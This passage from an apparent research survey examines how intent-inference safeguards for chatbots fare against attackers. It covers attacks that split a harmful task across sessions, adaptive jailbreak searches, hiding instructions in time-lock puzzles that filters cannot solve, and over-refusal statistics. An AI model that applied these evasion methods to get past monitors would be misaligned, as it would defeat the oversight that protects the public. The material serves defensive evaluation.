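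The same researchers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new teen accounts, and no linked parent account received an alert. In broader testing they received four alerts, all from accounts with longer conversation histories, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). The system may need some history before it acts, or alerts may not have been active yet on some of the new accounts. OpenAI said that alerts begin only three hours after a parent links the accounts, and some of the new accounts were still within that period. Four alerts are too few to show which explanation is right.

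### Separate accounts and other providers

A safety summary can connect two conversations only if OpenAI can tell that they belong to the same user. A second account takes little effort to open and starts with no summaries. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* reports that the future Tumbler Ridge school shooter opened another account after OpenAI deactivated the first in 2025. One company's summaries also don't help when a user takes the next question to a competitor's chatbot or to a model running on their own computer.

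This gap matters for decomposition because whoever collects the answers can combine them outside any chatbot. *Magnet* (2026), which argues for monitoring each user or organisation instead of each chat, reports that decomposed misuse succeeded 37.4% of the time on average when every part went to a fresh agent. Some models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no easier to misuse this way, so the need for memory across conversations depends partly on which model answers.

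Several researchers have tried to connect requests across conversations. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a system that retrieves a user's earlier requests when they seem to serve the same hidden goal, even if the wording and topic differ, and then classifies them together. Its developers present it as a tool for monitoring and for deciding what to examine first, not as a complete defence. An operator would have to keep and search sensitive histories, and the system would miss requests split among providers, accounts or anonymous sessions. The developers could not estimate how common such attacks are because they lacked real usage logs. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a monitor that reasoned over many independent conversations reduced misuse, but splitting a task into smaller requests still often defeated it.

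An operator could try to guess which accounts belong to the same person from timing, network routes and similarities between requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) analyses the two errors this can produce. If the operator links too few accounts, the parts of an attack stay separate and pass. If it links too many, it merges harmless requests from unrelated people into something that looks like an attack and blocks them all. For instance, a chemistry student, a gardener and a pool owner might each ask one innocent question about a household chemical, and the questions would look alarming only if the operator treated the three as one person.

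According to the same analysis, such a defence can work well if harmless requests of a given kind keep coming from groups the operator recognises, while attacks come from new ones. The operator can then be stricter with new groups and still block few harmless users. This would suit a specialised service with a stable set of customers much better than a public chatbot, where harmless people open new accounts every day.

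## Testing intent inference against an attacker who knows about it

Attackers can probably adapt to intent inference, but the published evidence doesn't show how much adapting helps them. Developers have mostly tested these defences on attacks that weren't designed with them in mind. Of the main designs, only SENTINEL has been tested against attacks on its inference step, and its own developers ran that test.

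### Three strengths of test

A static test is the weakest kind, and a general search is stronger. In a general search, a person or program sends a request to the defended system, reads the reply, revises the request and tries again, without using any knowledge of how the defence works. Such a search can fail for reasons that have little to do with how good the defence is. Yeo and colleagues report that one of their search attacks could not run in its usual form against Intent-FT because every reply opens with a statement of intent. An attacker who knew the design would adapt the attack. Yeo and colleagues also let an attack make fewer calls than usual because the smaller number was enough to beat undefended models on the first iteration, but it may be too small against a defended model.

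In the strongest kind of test, the attacker knows what the estimate of intent depends on and tries to make it wrong. For backtranslation, this tests whether a draft answer always reveals the harm, and for SAID, whether a one-sentence summary always keeps the user's goal. Both steps are vulnerable because they read text that the attacker wrote or influenced. Pratap and colleagues point out that a keyword scorer can fail only by not flagging a conversation, whereas a language model that scores the conversation can itself be attacked.

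An operator running this kind of test has an advantage over real attackers because it can show its testers the system's estimate of intent after every attempt. The testers can then see the estimate start to go wrong before any attack succeeds, so a small team may find weaknesses that would otherwise take much longer to find.

The table classifies the main defences by the strongest published test of each. The test of backtranslation comes from *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies attackers who choose among existing attacks within a fixed budget.

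| Defence | Strongest published test | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | Attacks aimed at the inference step | Its developers |
| Intent-FT | General search | Its developers |
| Intention Analysis | General search | Yeo and colleagues, as a comparison |
| BIID | General search | Its developers |
| Backtranslation | General search | *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* |
| SRD-GUARD | Fixed attacks | Its developers |
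| SAID | Fixed attacks | Its developers |
| Classifiers trained with intent labels | Fixed prompts | Their developers |
| Sequential monitors | Fixed conversations | Their developers and two other groups |
| ChatGPT's safety summaries | Fixed conversations | OpenAI |

The table ranks only the tests, so a defence near the bottom may be stronger than one near the top. But a claim that a defence withstands informed attackers needs the kind of test in the first row, preferably run by people with no stake in the result.

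### Developers who attacked their own defences

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, tested their own detector against attacks adapted to it. The detector is related to intent inference but doesn't estimate the purpose of a request. It adds noise to the numbers that represent a few words of the request, and labels the request a jailbreak if the model refuses in any of a limited number of tries. This relies on successful jailbreaks being fragile. An attacker typically starts from a request the model refuses and revises it until one version gets through, so a small disturbance should bring the refusal back.

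For the adaptive test, the researchers assumed that the attacker knows the defence. They ran two general search attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, against the defended model. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | PAIR: no defence | PAIR: fixed | PAIR: adaptive | AutoDAN-Turbo: no defence | AutoDAN-Turbo: fixed | AutoDAN-Turbo: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 69 | 0 | 2 | 75 | 26 | 33 |
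| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 10 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 | 4 | 4 | 60 | 29 | 30 |

Adapting raised the success rate by at most seven points. This is encouraging, but the searches may have been weak. In the same experiment, AutoDAN-Turbo's success against SmoothLLM on Qwen fell from 53% to 49% when it adapted. An attacker can reuse the original attack, so the drop suggests either that the search added little or that results vary by several points between runs. Adapting helped much more against Erase-and-Check on Vicuna, where PAIR's success rose from 6% to 18%.

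Lin and colleagues describe no attack built to violate the fragility assumption, which puts their test in the middle category. Their results suggest such an attack would be worth trying. The detector caught at least 87% of PAIR's successful prompts but only 52% to 68% of AutoDAN-Turbo's, so some jailbreaks are already less fragile than others. The detection figures also don't reflect the extra computation the design requires. A harmless request passes only after every try has failed, so with a limit of 50 tries it needs 50 extra runs of the model.

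A closer parallel is a defence against a different problem, malicious instructions hidden in the web pages and files that an AI agent reads. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has the model list the instructions it intends to follow, then traces each one to its source. If the source is untrusted, the system alerts the user or removes the suspicious text. The researchers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and the model's weights, and designed the listing step to resist attempts to corrupt it. In one web-browsing test, attack success fell from 100% to 8.5% with one model and from 72.6% to 10.9% with another.

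This shows that an intent-extraction step can withstand a serious attack, but the result may not apply to inferring a user's purpose. A hidden instruction works only if the model follows it, so the model always has an instruction to list. Kang and colleagues expect their defence to hold for roughly this reason, since an instruction meant to evade the list should also appear on it. But a user with a harmful purpose can leave that purpose out of the request.

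### Two broader findings

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. *Friend or Foe* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found that models almost always interpreted reworded harmful requests as ordinary requests for knowledge.

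Neither finding gives a failure rate for any particular deployed feature. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence in isolation, with a large computing budget, because they were testing whether it could be broken, not how much effort that took. At least half of the 12 defences do not estimate a user's purpose. Some of these add instructions to the model, and others train it against known attacks. A company may also combine its safeguard with other controls that an attacker has to get past.

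Ding and colleagues tested four models on 100 requests, with no conversation history or operator instructions. The models chose among three descriptions of the user's aim. A deployed safeguard might also be able to use earlier messages or a draft answer. "A question for knowledge" may correctly describe the aim of most people who would send such a request. If so, the models' mistake was to treat the most likely purpose as the only one that mattered.

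Still, there is no good reason to expect intent inference to be an exception. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Developers who claim that their safeguard can withstand such attacks should have to demonstrate it.

### What attackers learn from refusals and published designs

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, describe mathematically how an attacker learns about a safeguard from its replies, though they don't measure this in a real system. Let Ξ be whatever the attacker doesn't know about the system, and q(Ξ) the attacker's current beliefs about it. After trying an action a and seeing a signal Z, such as a refusal or a delay, the attacker updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule:

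q_new(Ξ) ∝ q(Ξ) × p(Z | Ξ, a, earlier exchanges, public design).

If Z is equally likely whatever Ξ is, the attacker learns nothing. The more Z depends on Ξ, the more the attacker learns.

An observer who sees only whether the system answered or refused gets at most one bit of information per attempt. If each refusal also names one of eight policy categories, there are nine possible outcomes and the limit rises to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Operators can reduce this by giving the same refusal every time. In the idealised case, the wording then reveals nothing, though the fact of refusal still does. Dutta and colleagues add that length, formatting and response time can also reveal information, and that limiting the number of attempts caps the total an attacker can learn.

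The drawback of uninformative refusals is that a nurse whose question the system misread won't know what to clarify. The operator has to decide how much explanation harmless users need, and Dutta and colleagues account for this in their model by requiring a minimum level of usefulness for those users.

If users can see the statement of intent that opens each Intent-FT reply, an attacker learns how the model interpreted each version of a request, which is far more useful than learning only whether it refused. Operators should log these statements but hide them from users.

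Publishing a design saves attackers the attempts they would need to discover it. An attacker who knows that a system summarises requests before judging them has less to guess, and one who also knows its exact instructions and threshold can practise on a copy. But outsiders can find faults only in a design they know about. Pratap and colleagues argue that developers should publish the main assumption behind every defence in a form that others can test.

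A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, its assumptions and the test results, but keep private the details that the operator can change quickly. The operator can measure how much it relies on secrecy by running the evaluation twice, first giving the simulated attackers only the public information and then giving them everything. If attacks succeed much more often in the second run, the protection will weaken as details leak.

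### Specifying an adaptive evaluation

NIST advises researchers to try to break their own defences, and this advice suits operators too. The operator should write down eight things before testing starts so that the attempt is informative. The example below is for a chatbot with an intent-inference safeguard, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker knowledge | First round: the published description. Second round: all instructions and thresholds as well |
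| Feedback | First round: replies as users see them. Second round: the estimate of intent as well |
| Attempts | Up to 300 for each of 50 harmful goals |
| Skill | An automated search and six experienced testers, two of them experts in the subject |
| Time | 40 hours per tester over two weeks |
| Judge | A model scores every reply; two experts check all apparent successes and a sample of failures |
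| Harmless traffic | 5,000 real requests, including 1,000 on sensitive subjects, with the same settings |
| Stopping rule | Stop work on a goal after a confirmed success or 300 attempts; restart the count if the safeguard changes |

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which studies a defence that reads a model's internal states, shows how precise the first element can be. It lists what the attacker has, including the detector's calibration data and thresholds, and specifies that the defender expects adaptive attacks but hasn't seen the particular ones. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer is unsafe and the detector fails to flag it. The second condition excludes attacks that the system would have stopped.

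The choice of testers matters because automated attacks on language models are still slow and unreliable. According to Nasr and colleagues, experienced people routinely outperform them, so a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a defence is safe. Nasr and colleagues would not consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. An operator that expects only less capable attackers may reasonably test against those, but it should then claim protection only against them.

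A longer search gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe replies as harmful, it will report at least one false success in about 95% of runs of 300 attempts. An automated search makes this worse because it keeps whatever scores well, including replies that only look harmful. People therefore need to check the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did for all of theirs.

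The harmless-traffic test must use the same settings as the attack test. Otherwise, an operator could report results from strict settings on one and lenient settings on the other. The choice of harmless requests also affects the measured false-alarm rate. Lin and colleagues reported rates between zero and 2% on AlpacaEval and on IFEval, a set of 541 ordinary instructions. Neither set is designed to resemble attacks, so these rates are weak evidence about over-refusal. Even a detector that flagged none of the 541 instructions could have a true false-positive rate of about 0.55%, or 5,500 refusals per million harmless requests.

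The stopping rule keeps developers from ending the test while the results look good. It also keeps them from patching the safeguard after each successful attack while leaving the old failures in the total, which would produce a final rate that combines results from different versions of the safeguard. The operator should also repeat the test after any major change to the model or its safeguards. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* notes that a ranking of attacks can go out of date when the deployment changes.

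### What a test without successful attacks can show

If testers make 100 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. The earlier figure of nearly 4% for the audit's models comes from a stricter, two-sided calculation.

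A rate well below 3% can still be too high. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be under about 0.017%. Demonstrating such a low rate would take around 17,500 independent attempts, all of them failures.

When attempts are related, these figures can understate or overstate the risk. If 100 attempts consist of ten ideas with ten variants each, and the variants of an idea always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials. Even if all ten fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26%. A 1% average might also mean that one harmful goal in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, in which case repeating an attempt 300 times would achieve nothing for the other 99.

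Measuring repeated attempts directly is therefore better. In the example evaluation, testers have 300 attempts at each of 50 goals, and the result is the share of goals they achieve at least once. If they achieve none, the true share could still be about 6%. That figure accounts for related attempts and for testers who learn as they go, but neither it nor any statistical correction can account for an attacker who uses a method the testers never thought of.

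### Reasons adaptation may matter less

Disguising a request can make the answer worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. An attacker who hides a technical question in an elaborate story may get past the safeguard but receive an answer that is vague, wrong or mostly about the story. Examples include the failed transformations that Hong and colleagues saw and the over-softened attacks that passed BIID's checks. A judge that checks only whether the model complied would overstate the danger of such answers.

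The accuracy lost by disguising a request matters most to people who can't recognise a wrong answer, who may include many of those a public chatbot most needs to stop. Experts can correct the errors or ask again. The loss also depends on the disguise. A plain technical question that leaves out the purpose loses almost no accuracy, and an adaptive attacker can search for other disguises that lose little. An evaluation should therefore have subject experts judge whether the answers would help an attacker, and compare them with the answers the same model gives without any safeguards.

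More capable models may also be better at inferring intent. Ding and colleagues found that asking a model to analyse intent before answering helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 much more than the smaller Qwen-2.5. This fits the earlier evidence that weaker models often misread a request or ignore their own reading of it. But attackers can use better models too, and a more capable model may give a more accurate answer to a request it misreads. These results don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, so an operator should retest with each new model instead of assuming the safeguard has improved.

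Finally, a defence can be worth having even if it only forces attackers to make more attempts. Reducing the success rate from 12% to 1% raises the average number of independent attempts needed from about eight to 100, and each failure gives the operator a chance to notice. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 2% chance that the operator closes the account, and that this stops the attacker. If p is the success rate per attempt, the chance of succeeding before the account is closed is p / (p + 0.02(1 − p)), which is 87% when p is 12% but only 34% when p is 1%. Inferring intent more accurately would therefore cut the attacker's chances by more than half, although an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed in both cases.

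This benefit shrinks if attackers share what they find. One person may need 100 attempts to discover a way past the safeguard, while everyone who copies that method needs only a few. Testers should therefore repeat each successful attack from other accounts and for other harmful goals to see whether the next attacker would have to start over.

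## What the text cannot reveal about intent

Better models and harder testing can reduce the mistakes a detector makes when it reads a request, but they cannot supply facts that the request does not contain. Some limits would therefore remain even if the detector read every request correctly.

### The same words from different people

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone collecting information to help a virus escape immunity. If both type the same sentence into a new chat, a system that reads only the text has to treat them alike.

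Attacks that read like harmless requests limit a detector's recall, the share of attacks it flags. Suppose nothing in the text separates 30% of attacks from a group of harmless requests, and the operator will flag only 1% of that group. The detector will then flag about 1% of the matching attacks too. Even if it catches every other attack, its recall cannot exceed 70.3%.

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, describe the problem more generally. They study AI agents that damage the companies deploying them, for instance by forwarding an email to an outsider. The same action is harmless if the recipient is a trusted partner. For each attack a, they define E(a) as the set of facts needed to recognise it as harmful. If Ω(D) is the information that a detector D can use, its coverage of the attack is:

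Cover(D, a) = |E(a) ∩ Ω(D)| / |E(a)|

Detection is assumed never to get worse as coverage (the fraction of relevant facts available to the detector) rises, and to be close to zero below some threshold. Coverage can be misleading because some facts matter more than others. For example, a detector might have data on an email's contents and destination, but not on whether the recipient is authorised. Those are two of the three relevant facts, but they are not enough to classify the email.

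The experiments behind this idea are small. A general-purpose language model flagged 62.7% of harmful cases on one benchmark and 59.3% on another when given a description of the task, but 30.0% and 8.3% when given only the tool's name and settings. The lower figures come from just 15 and 12 cases, while the higher ones appear to come from much larger sets, and 30% of 15 is not a whole number of cases. In another test, adding the user's goal to the input of Zhang and Jiang's own safety system did not improve detection. They conclude that a detector must be able to use the information it receives. That is plausible, but it makes the idea hard to refute, since they could explain any failure by calling the information unusable. The argument about identical requests doesn't depend on these results.

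An operator could ask users why they want the information, but Wybitul points out that an attacker can easily make up whatever context the system relies on. A stated harmful purpose is still useful evidence, because few people have a reason to invent one. Claims of a harmless purpose are much weaker evidence, and attackers will make them more often as detectors give them more weight. Stronger evidence has to come from outside the conversation, for example from a check of the user's identity or profession.

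### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

Even when the text does contain evidence, most flags can be wrong. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million requests, it produces these results:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct. The detector is still informative, because a flag multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 0.95/0.01, or 95. But those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 105. The detector therefore flags about 105 harmless requests for every malicious one.

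Better recall would hardly change this, since even with perfect recall only 0.99% of flags would be right. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 8.7%. For half of all flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests. For comparison, Wybitul cites a wrongful refusal rate of around 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters developed by Anthropic. At that rate and 95% recall, 1.9% of flags in the example would be right.

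How the operator should respond to a flag depends on how much the response burdens harmless users. In this example, a response is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one attack outweighs the harm of imposing that response on 105 harmless requests. A more careful answer or a short delay for a second check easily meets this standard. Refusing may meet it too if the answer could help someone kill many people. A ban almost never will, because it takes the whole service away from someone who is 99% likely to have done nothing wrong.

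Banning users after one flag would also eventually remove most regular customers. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence, but only if the detector isn't repeating the same mistake, as it could with a toxicologist who asks about poisons every working day.

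A second check can make flags much more reliable if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it also has the same recall and false-positive rate, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests remain flagged, and 47% of the flags are correct. But if it flags 20% of the harmless requests that the first check wrongly flagged, about 2,000 of them remain and only 4% of the flags are correct. The second check should therefore use evidence that the first did not have.

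Human reviewers can provide some of that evidence, but their time is limited. At three minutes per flag, they would need about 505 hours to review all 10,094 flags, and under ten hours to review the 190 left after a good second check. Wybitul suggests matching the response to the detector's confidence. A system could refuse at once when confidence is high. When it is low, the system could write the answer, log the exchange more closely and review the answer before the user receives it.

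### Harmless intentions and harmful results

Knowing the user's purpose would not be enough to tell whether an answer is safe. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a request's semantic risk (how dangerous its language and background sound) from its outcome risk (how much harm an answer could do).

| | Low outcome risk | High outcome risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low semantic risk | The model should answer | The model should refuse, but may answer because the request sounds harmless |
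| High semantic risk | The model should answer, but may refuse because the request sounds dangerous | The model should refuse |

To test this, the researchers wrote 150 groups of four requests. Each request combines a background sentence, which sets the semantic risk, with a question, which sets the outcome risk. They measured how often 12 models failed when the two risks differed. Llama-3-8B had a jailbreak rate of 17.9% and an over-refusal rate of 64.6%. Gemma-3-12B had nearly the opposite problem, with rates of 68.6% and 18.5%. Reasoning before answering did not reliably fix these failures. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had a slightly lower jailbreak rate than the ordinary version (18.1% versus 20.3%) but a much higher over-refusal rate (57.5% versus 38.2%).

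Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on wording and neglect outcomes. The results support the first claim better than the second. A model guided only by wording would have both rates at 100%, and none of the 12 models comes close.

Training can help with both errors. After fine-tuning on 4,000 examples that reason about consequences, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 35.3% of harmful requests in persuasive language, down from 72.8%, and answered 70.6% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 65.6%. However, training on the same prompts with ordinary safety reasoning gave rates of 42.2% and 68.4% respectively, so the focus on consequences accounts for the smaller part of each improvement.

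The scheme leaves open how to treat a background sentence that states the user's intent as well as containing alarming words. The whittling request that mentions killing a sister would have high semantic risk but low outcome risk, so the scheme, read literally, implies that the model should answer, whereas Anthropic's guidance tells Claude to refuse. An operator has to decide whether stated malice is itself a reason to refuse, or only when the answer would make harm more likely.

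Conversely, a user who means no harm may be about to cause it. For example, a camper might send a photo of a small tent with a lit charcoal grill inside and ask how best to arrange the sleeping bags. An intent detector would correctly classify the purpose as harmless, but a model that answered only the question could contribute to a death from carbon monoxide.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (*OOD-MMSafe*, 2026) collected 455 image-question pairs of this general type, in which the danger comes from the situation rather than a malicious request. They also tested the questions rewritten to state a malicious purpose and, separately, the original questions with a written safety policy for the relevant category of harm. The table shows, for four of the 13 models, the percentage of cases in which the model completely failed to identify the risk.

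| Model | Original question | Malicious version | Original question with safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 0.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.0 | 4.8 | 17.6 |

These rates overstate how often models miss such dangers in ordinary use, because Wen and colleagues kept cases on which leading models had failed. That selection also exaggerates the gap between the first two columns. The policies may have helped partly by telling the model what kind of danger to look for. Even so, the improvement suggests that the models could recognise many of these risks but did not check for them unless the request prompted them to.

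A safeguard built only to infer malicious intent would not flag any of the original cases. An operator that also wants to prevent accidents needs a separate check on what could happen if the user followed the answer.

### Recognising harm and helping anyway

Earlier tests showed that a model can identify a harmful request and still answer it. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in assistants built into devices such as smart glasses, which see and hear what the wearer does. Its benchmark has 2,902 harmful requests, each paired with a first-person video clip of three to ten seconds.

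The researchers tested each model's understanding of a request separately from its answer. They asked the model what the user wanted to do, then whether that could cause harm, to whom, how and with what result. Another model, GPT-4.1, compared the replies with reference answers. A request counted as understood if the model identified the intended action and scored at least three out of five for its description of the harm. This threshold matched human judgements best on a sample of 225 responses, with a balanced accuracy of 0.894.

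Han and colleagues sort requests into four groups: the ideal guard (understood and refused), reflexive refusal (refused without understanding), the alignment gap (understood but answered) and the comprehension gap (neither understood nor refused). The table gives the percentage of requests in each group for five of the nine models in this test.

| Model | Ideal guard | Reflexive refusal | Alignment gap | Comprehension gap |
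|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 15.6 | 17.7 | 36.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 41.7 |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 64.5 |

The nine models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they did not. Excluding Meta's Muse Spark lowers these rates to about 40% and 23%. The difference does not prove that understanding caused the refusals, because the most blatant requests are probably both the easiest to understand and the most likely to be refused.

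Better understanding would bring Gemini only a limited benefit. It refused 42% of all requests and about half of those it understood. If it understood every request and still refused about half, its overall refusal rate would rise by about seven points. For each of the seven open models, the comprehension gap was the largest group, so their main problem is understanding requests.

The test may overstate how much the models understood while they were answering. Asking a model directly about harm prompts it to consider the harm, which it might not have done when it only received the request. Some of the alignment gap may therefore come from models failing to consider harm as they answer, which a separate intent-inference step could fix.

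Understanding also depended on who would be hurt. Gemini understood 84.4% of requests that endangered someone visible in the video but only 46.8% of those that endangered the wearer. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice.

### What theory rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a perfect filter is impossible even in principle, because filtering by meaning can be undecidable, so that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. They rely on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about what programs do rather than how their code looks. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly sort every possible program into the two groups. Because a language model can read and write programs, no filter can correctly separate all the harmful ones from the harmless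 ones.

The theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also rules out only a method that is always right. A filter can still classify most programs correctly and refuse those it can't resolve. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and is still useful.

Their other main argument applies to text of limited length. Suppose a filter forbids an answer y and permits an answer x, and let g be a reversible transformation that turns y into x. If the user may know how to reverse g, x could be an encoded version of y, so a filter that judges by meaning has to forbid x as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer, so the filter must either permit everything or forbid everything.

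This conclusion assumes that the model carries out the transformation accurately, that the filter judges the answer without knowing which transformations the user can reverse, and that the filter must forbid anything that could conceivably carry forbidden content. The last assumption is the least realistic. A cake recipe could in theory be a coded message, but it almost never is, so a filter that works with probabilities can let it through. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the result doesn't cover systems that consider requests and answers together, and that they did not examine methods that use a model's internal states.

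Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address a more practical constraint, the time a filter has to work. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The puzzle they use depends on calculating

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that anyone else has to square a number t times in sequence, and that using more computers at once does not help.

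Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there could be a model and a second source of prompts such that the second source makes the model produce harmful output and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. In the proof, each harmful prompt looks ordinary but conceals an instruction inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

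The proof shows that such a model could exist, not that any deployed model works this way. Ball and colleagues had to construct one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have seemed equally artificial before someone exploited them. A flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain looked like a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when someone used it to steal more than $60 million.

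A further theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. The proof uses an imaginary judge, which can solve a puzzle the filter can't, to define which answers are harmful. This represents cases where nobody can work out an answer's consequences in advance, but it has little bearing on answers whose danger an expert would see at once.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which is right if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. Their theorems do not estimate how often a filter will miss attacks on an actual chatbot. The main theorem does not apply to a filter about as powerful as the model, and none of them covers a filter with full access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues question why anyone would build such a powerful filter instead of using it to answer users directly. One reason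 is that a model used only to judge requests does not also have to be helpful, and Han and colleagues' results show how often helpfulness seems to take priority when a model has to do both.

The main theorem does support a practical warning about small filters placed in front of much stronger models. The model may understand a request that the filter can't interpret. Wybitul notes that operators sometimes accept this difference in ability so that replies stay fast, and that attackers can exploit it.

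More computing power could in principle overcome the obstacle in that theorem, but it would not help distinguish the two people asking about viral proteins, because nothing in the text reflects their different purposes.

### Reducing harm without knowing the purpose

A safeguard can be useful even if it never identifies which users are malicious. The harm from misuse depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much harm each success enables. If a safeguard halves both the success rate and the average harm per success, expected harm falls by three quarters.

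OpenAI follows this approach when it trains models on the safety of their answers. The training penalises unsafe answers according to their severity, which should make the model's remaining mistakes less dangerous. Yuan and colleagues report that it did in their comparisons, including one between GPT-5 and the older o3. The impossibility proofs do not conflict with this result, because a reduction in harm is a much weaker claim than a guarantee.

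However, some cautious answers are safer than others. Uppaal and colleagues sorted replies to ambiguous requests by the kind of help they gave. Replies that stayed on the risky topic but left out the practical steps were still often unsafe, since a general explanation can reveal how something works or where it is weak. Replies that gave concrete help with a safer task instead were unsafe much less often. For example, a model asked how to get into a locked phone could explain how to prove ownership to the manufacturer.

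This kind of caution doesn't have to make answers much less useful. When a model answered both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a task safely, its helpfulness fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, those may have been the easier tasks, and a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded both safety and helpfulness.

Judging the answer does not solve the problem of decomposition, where each answer may be safe by itself, and it restricts everyone who sends the same words equally. If the full answer to the question about viral proteins is too dangerous for a stranger, the vaccine researcher will not get it either, unless the operator has another way to find out who is asking.

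## Choosing layers that fail for different reasons

An operator that cannot find out who is asking can still gather more evidence about what is happening, because a safeguard can check the model's internal states, its answer and the rest of the conversation as well as the request. Layered safeguards use several of these sources, and misuse must get past every layer to succeed. Their effectiveness depends less on the number of layers than on whether the attacks that get past one layer also get past the next.

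### What each layer sees

Most technical stacks combine some of these five layers.

| Layer | Evidence it has that the others lack | Typical reason for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The answering model's full reading of the request while it decides what to write | The same model also has to be helpful |
| Input check | The request as read by a separate component that has no answer to write | The request hides its purpose or leaves it out |
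| Activation probe | The internal states the answering model produces as it reads and writes | The states resemble those of a harmless exchange |
| Output classifier | The text the user is about to receive | The answer looks harmless, or makes sense only alongside the request |
| Conversation check | How requests and answers fit together over several turns | The other parts are in another account or service |

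Intent inference can serve as any of these layers. Intention Analysis strengthens the model's own refusals, SRD-GUARD checks the input, backtranslation works from the output, and a sequential monitor checks the conversation. Before adding another layer, an operator should therefore identify which evidence its intent-inference step uses. If that step uses the request, another model checking the same request provides a second judgment but no new evidence. An output classifier could still catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

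An operator that rents a model can't retrain it or attach a probe, but can choose one with good refusal training and build the input, output and conversation checks itself.

### What another layer is worth

Suppose three layers each miss 20% of attacks, and the system blocks a request if any of them flags it. If the misses are independent, 0.8% of attacks (0.2³) get past all three.

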